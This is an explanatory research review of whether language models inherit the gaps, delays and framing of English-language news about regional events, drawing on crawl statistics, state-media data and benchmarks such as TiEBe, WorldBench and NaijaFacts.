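# Do language models inherit the lag and framing of English-language media on regional events?

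## What the question means and what would answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They learn about the world from very large collections of text, a good part of it in English. For a war in Sudan or an election in Pakistan, much of that English text comes from news reports or from pages that draw on them. Journalists report some conflicts every day and others hardly at all, and they describe events in terms their readers already know. A model that learns from this coverage may reproduce its gaps, delays and slant.

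People already rely on models for this kind of information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 survey figures showing that 7% of news consumers worldwide used chatbots for news every week. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) describes growing reliance on models in humanitarian work, both to warn of conflict early and to decide where resources go.

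### How a model comes to know about an event

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, software uses the collected text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts the next piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the training text for the company's model Claude Opus 5 ran to more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and came partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model can later reproduce facts about an event because they appeared often enough in the text, not because anyone entered them by hand. Parametric knowledge is what a model can reproduce this way, without looking anything up.

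In post-training, the next stage, the developer uses example answers, ratings and further exercises to turn the text predictor into an assistant. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes this stage as an effort to align the model's behavior with a written set of values, and acknowledges that the quality of the model's output varies by language. Post-training mostly changes a model's tone, caution and willingness to answer, so it can change how the model describes a war while leaving most of its information about the war unchanged.

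Every model has a training cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. A model's knowledge can become less reliable before that date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ran to July 2025, but *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic documentation page that compares several models, lists the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as February 2025. A likely reason for such a difference is that people keep writing about an event for months, so the training data contains less about events shortly before the cutoff.

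*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date to which its knowledge of that source actually corresponds, which can differ from the cutoff the developer reports. The paper traces the mismatch partly to recent web archives that contain a lot of old text. The same idea can be applied to subjects. A model's effective cutoff for US politics could be much later than its effective cutoff for fighting in Burkina Faso, even though the developer reports a single date for both. Lag is the time between an event and the point at which a model can report it correctly.

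Retrieval lets a model use information from after its training cutoff. The system sends a query to a search engine and passes the resulting documents to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Most commercial chatbots now do this for recent news. The answer may still inherit the lag and framing of English-language media, because a search engine can also favor some outlets and languages over others.

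### Four claims in one

The suspicion that models inherit the habits of the press bundles together four claims:

- Models know less about events that the English-language press covers thinly.
- They learn of those events later.
- They repeat the framing of the English-language press when they describe events.
- They forecast events in thinly covered places worse.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Knowing less and learning late look the same when a researcher tests only events from a single date, because the model fails to answer either way. Testing events of different ages can separate the two. If a model can't answer questions about last spring's floods in Nigeria but answers well about those of five years ago, the problem is lag. If it does just as badly on the older floods, waiting for the next model will probably not help. *LLMLagBench* (2025) applies a related method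 to whole models, looking for the point in time at which good answers about events give way to poor answers and refusals.

A model may absorb more framing about the events it knows best. If it was trained on many articles about a war, it can get every date right and still reproduce the articles' assumptions about who started it. Where coverage is thin, the model has less framing to pick up, although each of the few reports may then influence it more.

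Forecasting is even further removed from the question. In Nemkova's test, models had to predict whether deaths in armed conflict in a given country would exceed 130% of their recent level during a 30-day window. A model could fail at this despite knowing the history of a conflict well, or succeed with almost no such knowledge if someone supplied last month's figures.

The word "inherit" also implies a cause. If news coverage drives what models know, they should be less accurate about countries that get little coverage. But those countries also tend to be poor, with fewer people online and less text of every kind, which could also explain low accuracy. A convincing case has to show that the news text was in the training data and that it affected the model's answers.

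### What framing is

Much of the later research on framing uses the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993): "To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them prominent in a text, in a way that favors a certain view. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in US news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its source, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and US support for the other side as the solution.

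A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, US coverage presented the choice as one between immediate war and sanctions that would probably lead to war. It hardly treated negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. A reader could have checked every sentence, found no error, and still come away with a narrowed view of what was possible.

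A more recent example, on a smaller scale, is the coverage of an attack in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The New York Times headline read "At Least 24 Tourists Gunned Down by Militants in Kashmir." ThePrint's *Republicans on US House Foreign Affairs Committee take aim at NYT* reported that the committee's Republican majority objected to the word "militants" and posted a version of the headline with "terrorists" instead. Both words fit the same facts, but "terrorists" also condemns the attackers. The Tribune's *Pahalgam terror attack* noted that the Times article had quoted India's prime minister calling the shooting a "terror attack", so the disagreement was over which word the Times would use in its own voice.

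The two governments disagreed about more than wording. India blamed Pakistan and in early May launched a military response, Operation Sindoor. Pakistan denied involvement and called for an impartial investigation. In India's account, the problem is terrorism from across the border, the cause is Pakistan, and the remedy is force. In Pakistan's, the problem is an accusation without public proof, and the remedy is an inquiry. *Kashmir attacks* (Krishnan and Janjua, 2025) described the two countries as fighting over public perception during the crisis. A model that presents either account as settled has adopted a frame, even if it gives the correct date, place and death toll. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's wording and omissions with those of several presses, because there is no single right answer to score framing against.

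Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers. Similarly, slanted articles in a model's training data are a reason to test its answers for slant, but do not prove that the answers are slanted.

### Whose English

Here, "English-language press" means news published in English anywhere, including Lagos and Karachi as well as London. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya all have large English-language presses, with their own reporters, readers and political pressures. The Indian outlets The Tribune and ThePrint, for example, both reported on the headline dispute in English. The "US and British press" is one part of the English-language press. "Local-language press" means news in a main language of the region other than English, such as Hindi, Urdu, Hausa or Arabic.

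Studies easily conflate these categories. Nemkova introduces her subject with the literature on Western media bias, but she counts English-language articles from thousands of outlets worldwide. Her measure, the attention ratio, divides the number of these articles about a country's conflict by the number of recorded conflict events there. A low ratio shows that there is little English-language news per event, but not that US or British editors in particular neglected the conflict.

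US and British text may still dominate what models learn from. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of English-language websites, found that most came from the United States and the United Kingdom, though India ranked third. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that one widely used collection had only 0.06% as many pages from Pakistan as from the United States. But it located sites by their servers, and a newspaper in Lahore may well rent servers in Virginia, in which case its pages would count as American. How much of the regional English-language press reaches a model therefore has to be measured.

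Regional reporting is not a neutral standard for comparison either. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) condemns mainstream Indian media for their conduct during Operation Sindoor. For Pakistan, *Wartime Media Dynamics in Emerging Democracies* (2025) used 2,639 articles from three major English-language newspapers to examine whether war pushes political opposition out of the news. A model that echoed such newspapers would be repeating English-language framing, but from India or Pakistan.

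### Separating region from language

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions asked in English about British events, and 50% of questions asked in Hindi about Indian events. The 30-point gap could come from what the model knows about India, how well it handles Hindi, or both. Separating these explanations requires also asking about British events in Hindi and Indian events in English. The figures below are invented.

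| Correct answers (invented figures) | Question in English | Question in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the United Kingdom | 80% | 70% |
| Event in India | 60% | 50% |

The region gap is the 20-point difference within a column, where the language stays the same and the place changes. The language gap is the 10-point difference within a row, where the events stay the same and the language changes. If the model instead scored 65% on Indian events in Hindi, it would do better on those events in Hindi than in English, even though it does worse in Hindi on British events. That would suggest it had learned things about India from Hindi text that it had not learned from English text.

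Suzgun and colleagues' study of chatbots and news covers only two of the four cells. They wrote questions from six regional BBC services and asked each question in the language of its service, so Indian news came in Hindi and US news in English. They acknowledge that this design tightly couples region and language. It realistically tests what a Hindi speaker gets from a chatbot, but we cannot tell from a low Hindi score alone whether the region or the language caused it.

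Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) came closer in *TiEBe*. They generated English questions about notable events in 22 countries, then translated those about non-English-speaking countries into a local language. Comparing the English questions across countries measures the region gap, and comparing them with their translations measures the language gap. Nigeria is especially useful because its questions were not translated, so translation cannot explain a low score there. The design still lacks Hindi questions about British events, which would show how much accuracy the model loses in Hindi regardless of subject.

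A language gap is easier to trust than a region gap because it is measured on the same event. A region gap may appear simply because the Indian questions are about more obscure events than the British ones. Matching events by type and prominence helps, but no one can match them perfectly.

### What else could produce the same result

A model may get regional events wrong because it is weak in the language of the question, rather than because it inherited gaps in the news. Researchers can rule out this most obvious alternative explanation by asking in English. They should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. Almeida and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2-72B, lost accuracy in other languages largely because it declined to answer more often, which suggests caution more than missing facts.

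A model's slant can come from its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot Grok toward a particular political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's images of people after users found historical inaccuracies. Both cases may have had nothing to do with news text. To isolate the effect of text, researchers can take a model whose parameters are public, train it further on a known set of articles, and compare its answers before and after. Waight and colleagues did this with Chinese state-scripted news in one of their six studies, though they acknowledge that each study alone has other possible explanations.

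When a chatbot that searches the web makes an error, the search may have missed the right article, or the model may have misread it. Suzgun and colleagues separated these causes by sorting errors according to whether the system had found the right source, and by running the questions again with search switched off.

Some events are also harder to predict than others, for people as well as for machines. To predict them, Nemkova used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and gave it eleven facts about recent violence, such as total deaths and whether the trend was rising, without the name of the country. If this method does about as well in thinly covered countries as elsewhere but a language model does not, difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's weaker results. However, in Nemkova's main test the language models received only a country name and dates,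 so they lacked the recent figures that the statistical method had. A second test gave them monthly event counts, which reduces this difference in information but does not eliminate it.

The last rival explanation is the hardest to rule out because it concerns the answer key itself. Nemkova took her outcomes from ACLED, a database of political violence compiled partly from news reports, which undercounts events where the press has little access. Almeida and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia's yearly pages and the sources cited there, which gave them 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom and 248 about Nigeria. An event that no reporter or editor recorded never becomes a question, so tests of this kind probably overstate how much models know about the least covered places. If the key is built from English-language sources, a test can also understate what models know, because an answer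 that matches the local-language press may count as wrong. Suzgun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using BBC services staffed by local journalists who write in their own languages, though a British broadcaster still sets the standards for those services.

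## How regional news reaches the training data

Before a model can learn from a report about a flood in Sindh, a newsroom has to choose to cover the flood and put the report online. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, then has to find the page and have permission to copy it, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Researchers have measured the loss of reports at some of these stages much better than at others.

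### Which events become news

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge examined how four Norwegian newspapers presented crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Nemkova cites their article among works showing that a foreign crisis gets more attention when it happens nearby, occurs in a culturally familiar setting, or involves powerful countries.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg estimated that a disaster in Africa may have to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage on US television news. Cai, Chen and colleagues cite that estimate in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) and aimed to repeat the analysis on a much larger body of news. They searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for reports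 on 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. For each event, they first used software to select articles that were published within seven days of its start and contained words for the place and the type of event. They then used a language model to check, from the headline and first three sentences, whether each article described such an event. This left 27,441 articles.

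Half of the events had 13 or fewer English articles, while one had 2,405. Coverage rose with the number of deaths, the gross domestic product (GDP) of the country where the event happened, and that country's trade with the reporting country. GDP, more than geography, seemed to explain why African disasters got so little coverage. Thin news coverage and a general shortage of text are therefore likely to occur in the same countries, which makes their effects on a model hard to separate.

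Cai and colleagues also checked the keyword method that Eisensee and Strömberg had used to match news to disasters, and found significant errors. The 40-to-1 figure is therefore better read as a rough indication of scale. It also describes television coverage, not the web pages that a crawler copies.

### Articles per conflict event

For armed conflict, the attention ratio gives a more direct measure of what English-language news offers a model. Nemkova calculates it for each country as

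attention ratio = A / E

where A is the average number of articles per month about conflict in the country and E is the average number of conflict events recorded there per month. The articles come from GDELT, a database that indexes online news and codes the events it describes, and the events come from ACLED. The averages run from January 2020 to February 2026 and cover 22 countries.

Myanmar had the fewest articles per event, 0.29, or about one article for every three or four events. The ratio was 1.02 for South Sudan, 4.21 for Ukraine, 12.12 for Iran and 63.9 for Israel, the highest. Of the seven active conflict zones with the least coverage per event, five are in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the other two are Myanmar and Yemen.

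Ukraine's ratio of articles to events was middling because it had both the most articles of any country in the data, 1.1 million, and the most recorded events, 266,664. A model trained on those articles would have plenty of text about the war as a whole but might have almost nothing about a particular strike on one town. The total number of articles is probably the better guide to a model's coverage of a conflict, and the ratio to its coverage of a particular event within it.

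A low ratio does not mean that nobody covered the conflict, because GDELT leans heavily toward English and misses most reporting in Burmese, Hausa or Tigrinya. Nemkova accepts this because she wants to measure English text. A more serious problem is that dividing by a very small number of events gives a large result, so Belarus (15.34) and Poland both have high ratios although they had almost no armed conflict. Much of the Polish coverage concerned refugees from Ukraine. Nemkova kept both countries as controls for her forecasting test, but their ratios cannot be evidence that the press pays too much attention to conflict there.

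The units also vary. ACLED records protests as well as political violence, so a march and a massacre can each count as one event. GDELT articles are counted by web address, so a news-agency story republished on 50 websites can count 50 times. Nemkova treats Israel and Palestine as separate countries, with Palestine in her middle group, although many articles are about both. The contrast between Myanmar and Ukraine is easier to trust than Israel's exact score.

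### What the crawler collects

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, which consists mostly of web pages in English and a few other languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English makes up 41.06% of it. Arabic, with about 370 million speakers, makes up 0.65%, less than the 1.15% for Czech, which has about 10 million speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar figures, with English at 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers, and Arabic at 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, has 0.0046% of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that uses Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been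 biased towards English content".

FineWeb-2, an open collection of filtered non-English pages from Common Crawl, allows a comparison across more languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists its page counts by language for 2013 to 2024. Every language in the table below has more speakers than Czech, which has 66.1 million pages.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Compared with Czech |
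|---|---|---|
| Arabic (standard) | 62 million | 94% |
| Persian | 58.8 million | 89% |
| Hindi | 22.1 million | 33% |
| Bengali | 15.2 million | 23% |
| Urdu | 4.81 million | 7% |
| Swahili | 1.21 million | 1.8% |
| Pashto (southern) | 640,000 | 1.0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 0.9% |
| Amharic | 428,000 | 0.6% |

In FineWeb-2, Czech has between six and seven pages per speaker, Arabic has about one page for every six speakers, and Amharic has about one for every 80 native speakers. English is in a separate collection, FineWeb, where a single crawl from mid-2025 holds 197 million pages, three times as many as FineWeb-2 has in standard Arabic across all years.

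It is hard to tell how much of this imbalance comes from the web and how much from the crawler, because estimates of the web's language mix differ. *www state of multilingualism*, from the internet-language observatory OBDILCI, estimates that English accounts for 20.08% of web pages and Arabic for 3.65%. On those figures, English has double the share in Common Crawl that it has on the web, and Arabic has less than a fifth of its web share. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English on 49.6% of websites in February 2026, which would mean that Common Crawl has slightly less English than the web does. The first source counts pages and the second counts sites, and neither is a full census.

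The figures for South Asian languages suggest that the crawler does matter. OBDILCI gives Persian and Urdu almost equal shares of the web, 0.86% and 0.83%, yet FineWeb-2 has twelve times as many pages in Persian as in Urdu. Hindi has a slightly larger estimated share than Arabic but about a third as many pages. One possible reason is that much Hindi and Urdu text is on less-visited websites. Hindi's estimated share falls from 3.77% of all pages to 0.75% on the million most visited sites. The estimates for the whole web could also be too high. *Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (2025), a study of web accessibility, found at least 10,000 suitable websites in Hindi but not in Tamil or Telugu, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

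Common Crawl also runs a separate news archive, CC-News, which shows more directly whose journalism a developer can collect for free. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) covers its 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026 and assigns a country of origin to 83% of them. US outlets published 22.2% of the archive, Indian outlets 3.9% and British outlets 3.7%. No Arab or Sub-Saharan African country is among the fifteen with the most articles. The archive has about 507 million articles in English, 32 million in Arabic, 20 million in Hindi (slightly more than in Greek) and 42,000 in Yoruba, one of Nigeria's main languages.

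Many of the archive's English articles probably come from outside the US and Britain. The archive has 351 million articles from US and British outlets, equal to about 69% of its English articles. The true share could be somewhat different, since some US outlets publish in Spanish and a sixth of the archive has no known country. India has slightly more articles than the United Kingdom, 52.2 million to 49.7 million. Even if all the Hindi articles came from Indian outlets, India would still have about 32 million in other languages, many of them presumably in English. A model trained on this archive would therefore learn from a good deal of Indian journalism about India, but probably from much less Nigerian journalism about Nigeria.

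The archive's crawler finds articles through feeds and sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of a website's new pages. An outlet that doesn't maintain these lists, or that publishes mainly on social media or by radio, is less likely to appear in the archive, however good its reporting is.

### How much of the text is news

Estimates of the news share of open collections run from under 1% to more than a third, largely because they measure different things. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a small English model for classifying and searching text and gives its full training data mix. CC-News supplied 0.8% of the tokens in the first stage of training. But 79% came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of general web pages that can also include news, so the 0.8% counts only the text that the developers added specifically as news.

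News makes up a much larger share where researchers sorted web pages by subject or genre. For *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), a classifier labeled 28% of the Common Crawl portion as news, though it was only 78% accurate on test text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) found that news was the most common genre in all seven of its South Slavic collections. In *PashtoCorp* (2026), a collection of text in Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, news radio alone supplied 35.6% of the documents.

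If Hausa or Urdu resembles Pashto in this respect, a handful of newsrooms could supply much of a model's training text in those languages. There would be less text overall, and fewer books, forums and company websites to dilute the framing of the news. However, four collections are too few to establish a general pattern, and three of them are for European languages.

### What the filters keep

Common Crawl's pages include advertising, menus, spam and copies of the same text, so developers filter them heavily. An early step is to identify each page's language. Common Crawl does this with a program that recognizes 160 languages, and counts each page under the main language detected. Such programs make more mistakes in languages with little text to learn from. When Lazzaroni and colleagues ran two of them on the same news archive, one found about 41,500 Yoruba articles and the other about 26,000.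 For Javanese, the counts were about 8,000 and 49,000. A developer who keeps only pages labeled as a certain language may lose real articles, or keep text in another language, without noticing. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set covering 109 languages, is meant to measure such errors on real web pages.

Quality filters come next. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu is a classifier trained on ratings of how educational a page is. It could easily keep a long explanation of the causes of a war and discard a four-paragraph report that gunmen attacked a village on Tuesday, which is the kind of article that contains the date, the place and the death toll. How often this happens to regional news is an open question.

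*PashtoCorp* reports that removing news radio documents from the corpus made the resulting model slightly better at predicting Pashto text in general, because broadcast language is repetitive, but worse at recognizing names of people, places and organizations. A developer who measured only general text prediction would therefore have discarded the news.

Filtering also affects how often the same article appears in the training data. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but keeps copies in different crawls. Among the state media articles that Li and colleagues extracted, removing repeated web addresses cut the number in English from 79 million to 21 million, but the number in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million. An English article therefore appeared almost four times on average, and a non-English one about once. Models tend to retain repeated text better, so counts of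 distinct articles may understate the advantage of English. Older articles also benefit, because a page from 2014 has had many more chances to be crawled than a page from 2025. This is one reason for the large amount of old text that Cheng and colleagues observed in recent crawls.

### State media in the crawl

News from governments is usually free to read and plentiful in many languages. Li and colleagues began with State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by how far the state controls them. They matched the outlets to 1,183 web addresses and extracted every FineWeb and FineWeb-2 page from those addresses. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

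State media of all kinds account for 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share of those pages from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came mostly from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

The state-controlled share jumped to 93% mainly because the number of independent pages fell. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the period. Multiplying the shares shows that state-controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The change came in two steps. In 2016, state-controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

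A change of labels accounts for some of the rest. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media from independent to state-controlled. The agency's outlets include Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and the United States has more English pages in the collection than any other country. The new labels make the final figure higher, but the state-controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 ratings.

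"State-controlled" also covers very different newsrooms. Al Jazeera English counts as state-controlled because of its ties to Qatar, which has 3.58 million English pages in the collection. South Africa has slightly more, 3.75 million, but Nigeria has only 282,000, Kenya 210,000 and Pakistan 185,000. India is largely missing because its state media consist mainly of radio and television. Even a share below 1% may still matter, because a model may draw on it heavily for subjects that few other sources cover. Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese state text does shift a model's answers.

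State media make up a larger part of the text in several regional languages.

| Language | Pages from state media | State-controlled part of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| Pashto (southern) | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Arabic (standard) | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Swahili | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Urdu | 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Persian | 0.9% | 78.1% |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 36.3% |

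Hausa is the most surprising case. It is a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger, yet almost all of its roughly 40,000 state media pages come from outlets the database rates as independent. Nigeria's state outlets in the collection are all rated as controlled, and they supply only 323 non-English pages. Li and colleagues do not name the broadcasters behind the Hausa pages, but they are probably European, since the BBC, Germany's Deutsche Welle and Radio France Internationale all publish in Hausa. The BBC cannot have supplied all the Hausa pages, because British outlets have about 81,000 non-English pages in the collection and more than half are in Welsh or Scottish Gaelic, which leaves fewer than the Hausa total. Some must therefore come from Deutsche Welle, Radio France Internationale or a smaller independent outlet.

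The same reasoning applies to Amharic and Pashto. The database rates all the Ethiopian, Afghan and Pakistani state outlets in the collection as controlled, so the independent pages in those languages almost certainly come from abroad. This matters when researchers compare a model's answers in different languages. A model answering a question in Hausa may draw on Hausa text that editors in London, Bonn or Paris commissioned. If it describes an event in Kano much as it does in English, one reason could be that the Hausa and English articles came from similar newsrooms.

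### Permission to copy

Most websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may copy. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl obeys it and limits how fast it copies from any one site. As a result, Common Crawl notes, "Highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented" in its data. A newspaper can block Common Crawl while admitting a search engine, because each crawler identifies itself by name.

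Many publishers began blocking crawlers in 2023, once it was clear that AI developers were using their articles. CC-News peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and shrank from 2023 on. Lazzaroni and colleagues think the blocking may be responsible, but they do not test other explanations, such as outlets closing or changing their feeds. WorldStateMedia provides clearer evidence because it separates types of publisher. The number of independent pages collapsed in 2024 while the number of state-controlled pages changed much less, a difference that is hard to explain by a general problem with the crawler.

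Most of the countries that publish those independent pages are rich. Australia has the most independent English pages, followed by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland. When outlets like these block crawlers, the newest crawls lose a large supply of British and other Western public-service reporting, while Russian, Qatari and Singaporean state outlets remain. Regional newspapers that don't block could also make up a larger share of the crawls. Blocking may therefore make the open web less dominated by the US and British press, but not necessarily more independent.

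Pages that Common Crawl has already collected stay in its archive when a publisher changes its robots.txt to block the crawler. A model can still learn about the Syrian war in 2016 from BBC pages collected at the time, but its training data on an event in 2026 may come more from outlets that still allow the crawler.

Developers can also pay publishers for articles that crawlers can't reach, including those behind a paywall. OpenAI's early agreements were mainly with US and European publishers, including News Corp, the Financial Times, Axel Springer and Le Monde. These contracts may cover training, the display of articles in a chatbot's answers, or both, so an agreement doesn't prove that the articles are in the training data. Where contracts do cover training, they give one company's models access to newspapers that are disappearing from the open crawl. A newspaper in Lahore or Nairobi with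 no contract must either let developers use its articles for free or be left out of the training data.

Old newspapers avoid the permission problem but have their own geographical slant. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of text that is free to reuse, has 199.3 billion tokens of public-domain US newspapers and 110.8 billion of French ones. A model can learn from these how the French press described colonial Algeria, but not who won last month's election there.

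### What developers do not publish

None of these figures describes the training data of a leading commercial model. FineWeb and CC-News are open to anyone, and a large developer may use them, but it can also run its own crawler, buy archives and apply filters that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic has named Common Crawl as one of its sources, so the open collections are still relevant. Nemkova acknowledges that without access to the training data she can show only a correlation between press coverage and a model's behavior.

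Even a complete list of sources would not show how much weight each one received. In *ModernELECTRA*, CC-News supplied 0.8% of the tokens in the first stage of training, 3.8% in the second and none in the third. An outsider who knew only that the developers had used CC-News could not tell how many times, if at all, the model was trained on a given report from Maiduguri.

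## What models remember about events in different regions

Researchers without access to a model's training data can still test what it remembers by switching off web search, asking it about events and checking its answers. Almeida and colleagues did this with TiEBe, a benchmark of questions about news events. Most other tests of regional knowledge use official statistics, school exams or textbooks. Those tests are less directly related to news, but they cover more places and newer models.

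### Questions from Wikipedia's year pages

TiEBe draws on Wikipedia year pages, such as "2021 in Nigeria", which usually cite a news article for each event they list. Almeida and colleagues collected about 21,000 events from the pages for 22 countries and for the world, covering 2015 to April 2025. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 each event's description, date and cited source, and instructed it to write questions and answers that avoided overly specific details and facts that might still change, such as a current death toll. They excluded about 4,000 events because the sources had disappeared or could not be copied.

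DeepSeek-V3 also translated the questions for 16 of the countries. In total there were 23,446 questions in 13 languages, 17,370 of them in English. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered them without seeing the articles. The models included GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers. On a sample of 200, it disagreed with a human marker 11.5% of the time. It accepted 53% of the answers and the human accepted 58.5%, so the published scores are probably a little low. Regions can still be compared fairly if the marking was equally strict for every country, but a sample of 200 answers across 22 countries is too small to check that.

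### The region gap

For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. All nine models showed large differences between countries.

Part of this gap comes from the dates of the events. About 78% of the questions on DR Congo concern 2023 to 2025, compared with 31% of those on the United States. The models' training data ended in 2023 or 2024, so many of the Congolese events happened too late to be included. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with events from before 2023. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points.

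This fairer comparison leaves only 31 English questions on DR Congo, so chance alone could move its score by more than 15 points in either direction. The gap between the best and worst covered countries is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the exact score for any one country with so few questions is unreliable.

TiEBe covers the world unevenly. British and US events supply 43% of the English questions, while Nigeria, Ethiopia and DR Congo together supply 3%. India is the only South Asian country included, and the test covers neither Iran nor any Arab country. Almeida and colleagues had to leave out countries whose Wikipedia pages list too few events, which excludes much of Africa. A model's average score therefore largely reflects how it does on British and US events. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete lists of facts, has the same problem. Models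 did worst on African and Asian content, but North America supplies 78% of the questions.

Wikipedia's choice of events probably also makes the accuracy gap between regions look smaller than it is. For the same ten years, its pages list 4,466 British events and 319 Nigerian ones. The longer British list likely includes many minor events, while the Nigerian list may contain little besides major ones. If so, models were less accurate on major Nigerian events than on a mix of major and minor British ones.

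Models' accuracy on events before 2023 rose with a country's GDP. The Spearman correlation, which compares how countries rank on the two measures, was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was only 0.56, even with GDP on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy had little relation to population (Spearman correlation 0.15).

The link with GDP fits the idea that news coverage determines what models learn, but other text that richer countries produce could also explain it. A better test would count the articles about each event and check whether models recall heavily reported events better than other events in the same country, since this would hold the country's wealth constant.

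### What asking in English rules out

Translating the questions usually made little difference. For 10 of the 16 countries, average accuracy changed by less than 3 points between English and the local language. The large losses were in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better overall in the local languages.

The region gap was larger than the language gap for most countries in the test. It also appeared when every question was in English, so poor command of a local language cannot explain it. The most likely explanation is that the models' training text contained less about the events.

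Two other explanations are possible. A model may have read about an event in another language but be unable to use that knowledge in English. This would still imply thin English coverage, because otherwise the model could have learned the fact in English. Or the questions about some countries may have been harder, since each country's questions are about different events.

### The same question about different countries

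Official statistics avoid this problem, because a researcher can ask for the same figure in every country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and the unemployment rate, in about 200 countries. They measured the error as

error = |model's figure − true figure| / the larger of the two

so that a model that gives 8 million for a population of 10 million has an error of 0.2. The average was 0.316 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. Every model did worse on some regions than on others, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich.

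Those models are now several generations old. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach with newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Native speakers in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics. The researchers asked the models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. This makes it possible to separate the region gap from the language gap. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models in English and in Yorùbá, the language in which they did worst.

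| Question language | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

When asked in English, models score about 30 points lower on facts about Nigeria than on facts about the US or Britain. Asking in Yorùbá instead lowers scores by 9 points on Nigerian facts and by more than 20 on US and British ones. The drop is smaller for Nigerian facts because models know fewer of those answers in English to begin with.

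More capable models did not close the region gap. The three best models scored between 66% and 79% on the United States and the United Kingdom but at most 29% on Nigeria in English, a gap of at least 37 points. They had learned many more US and British statistics than the weaker models, but only a few more Nigerian ones.

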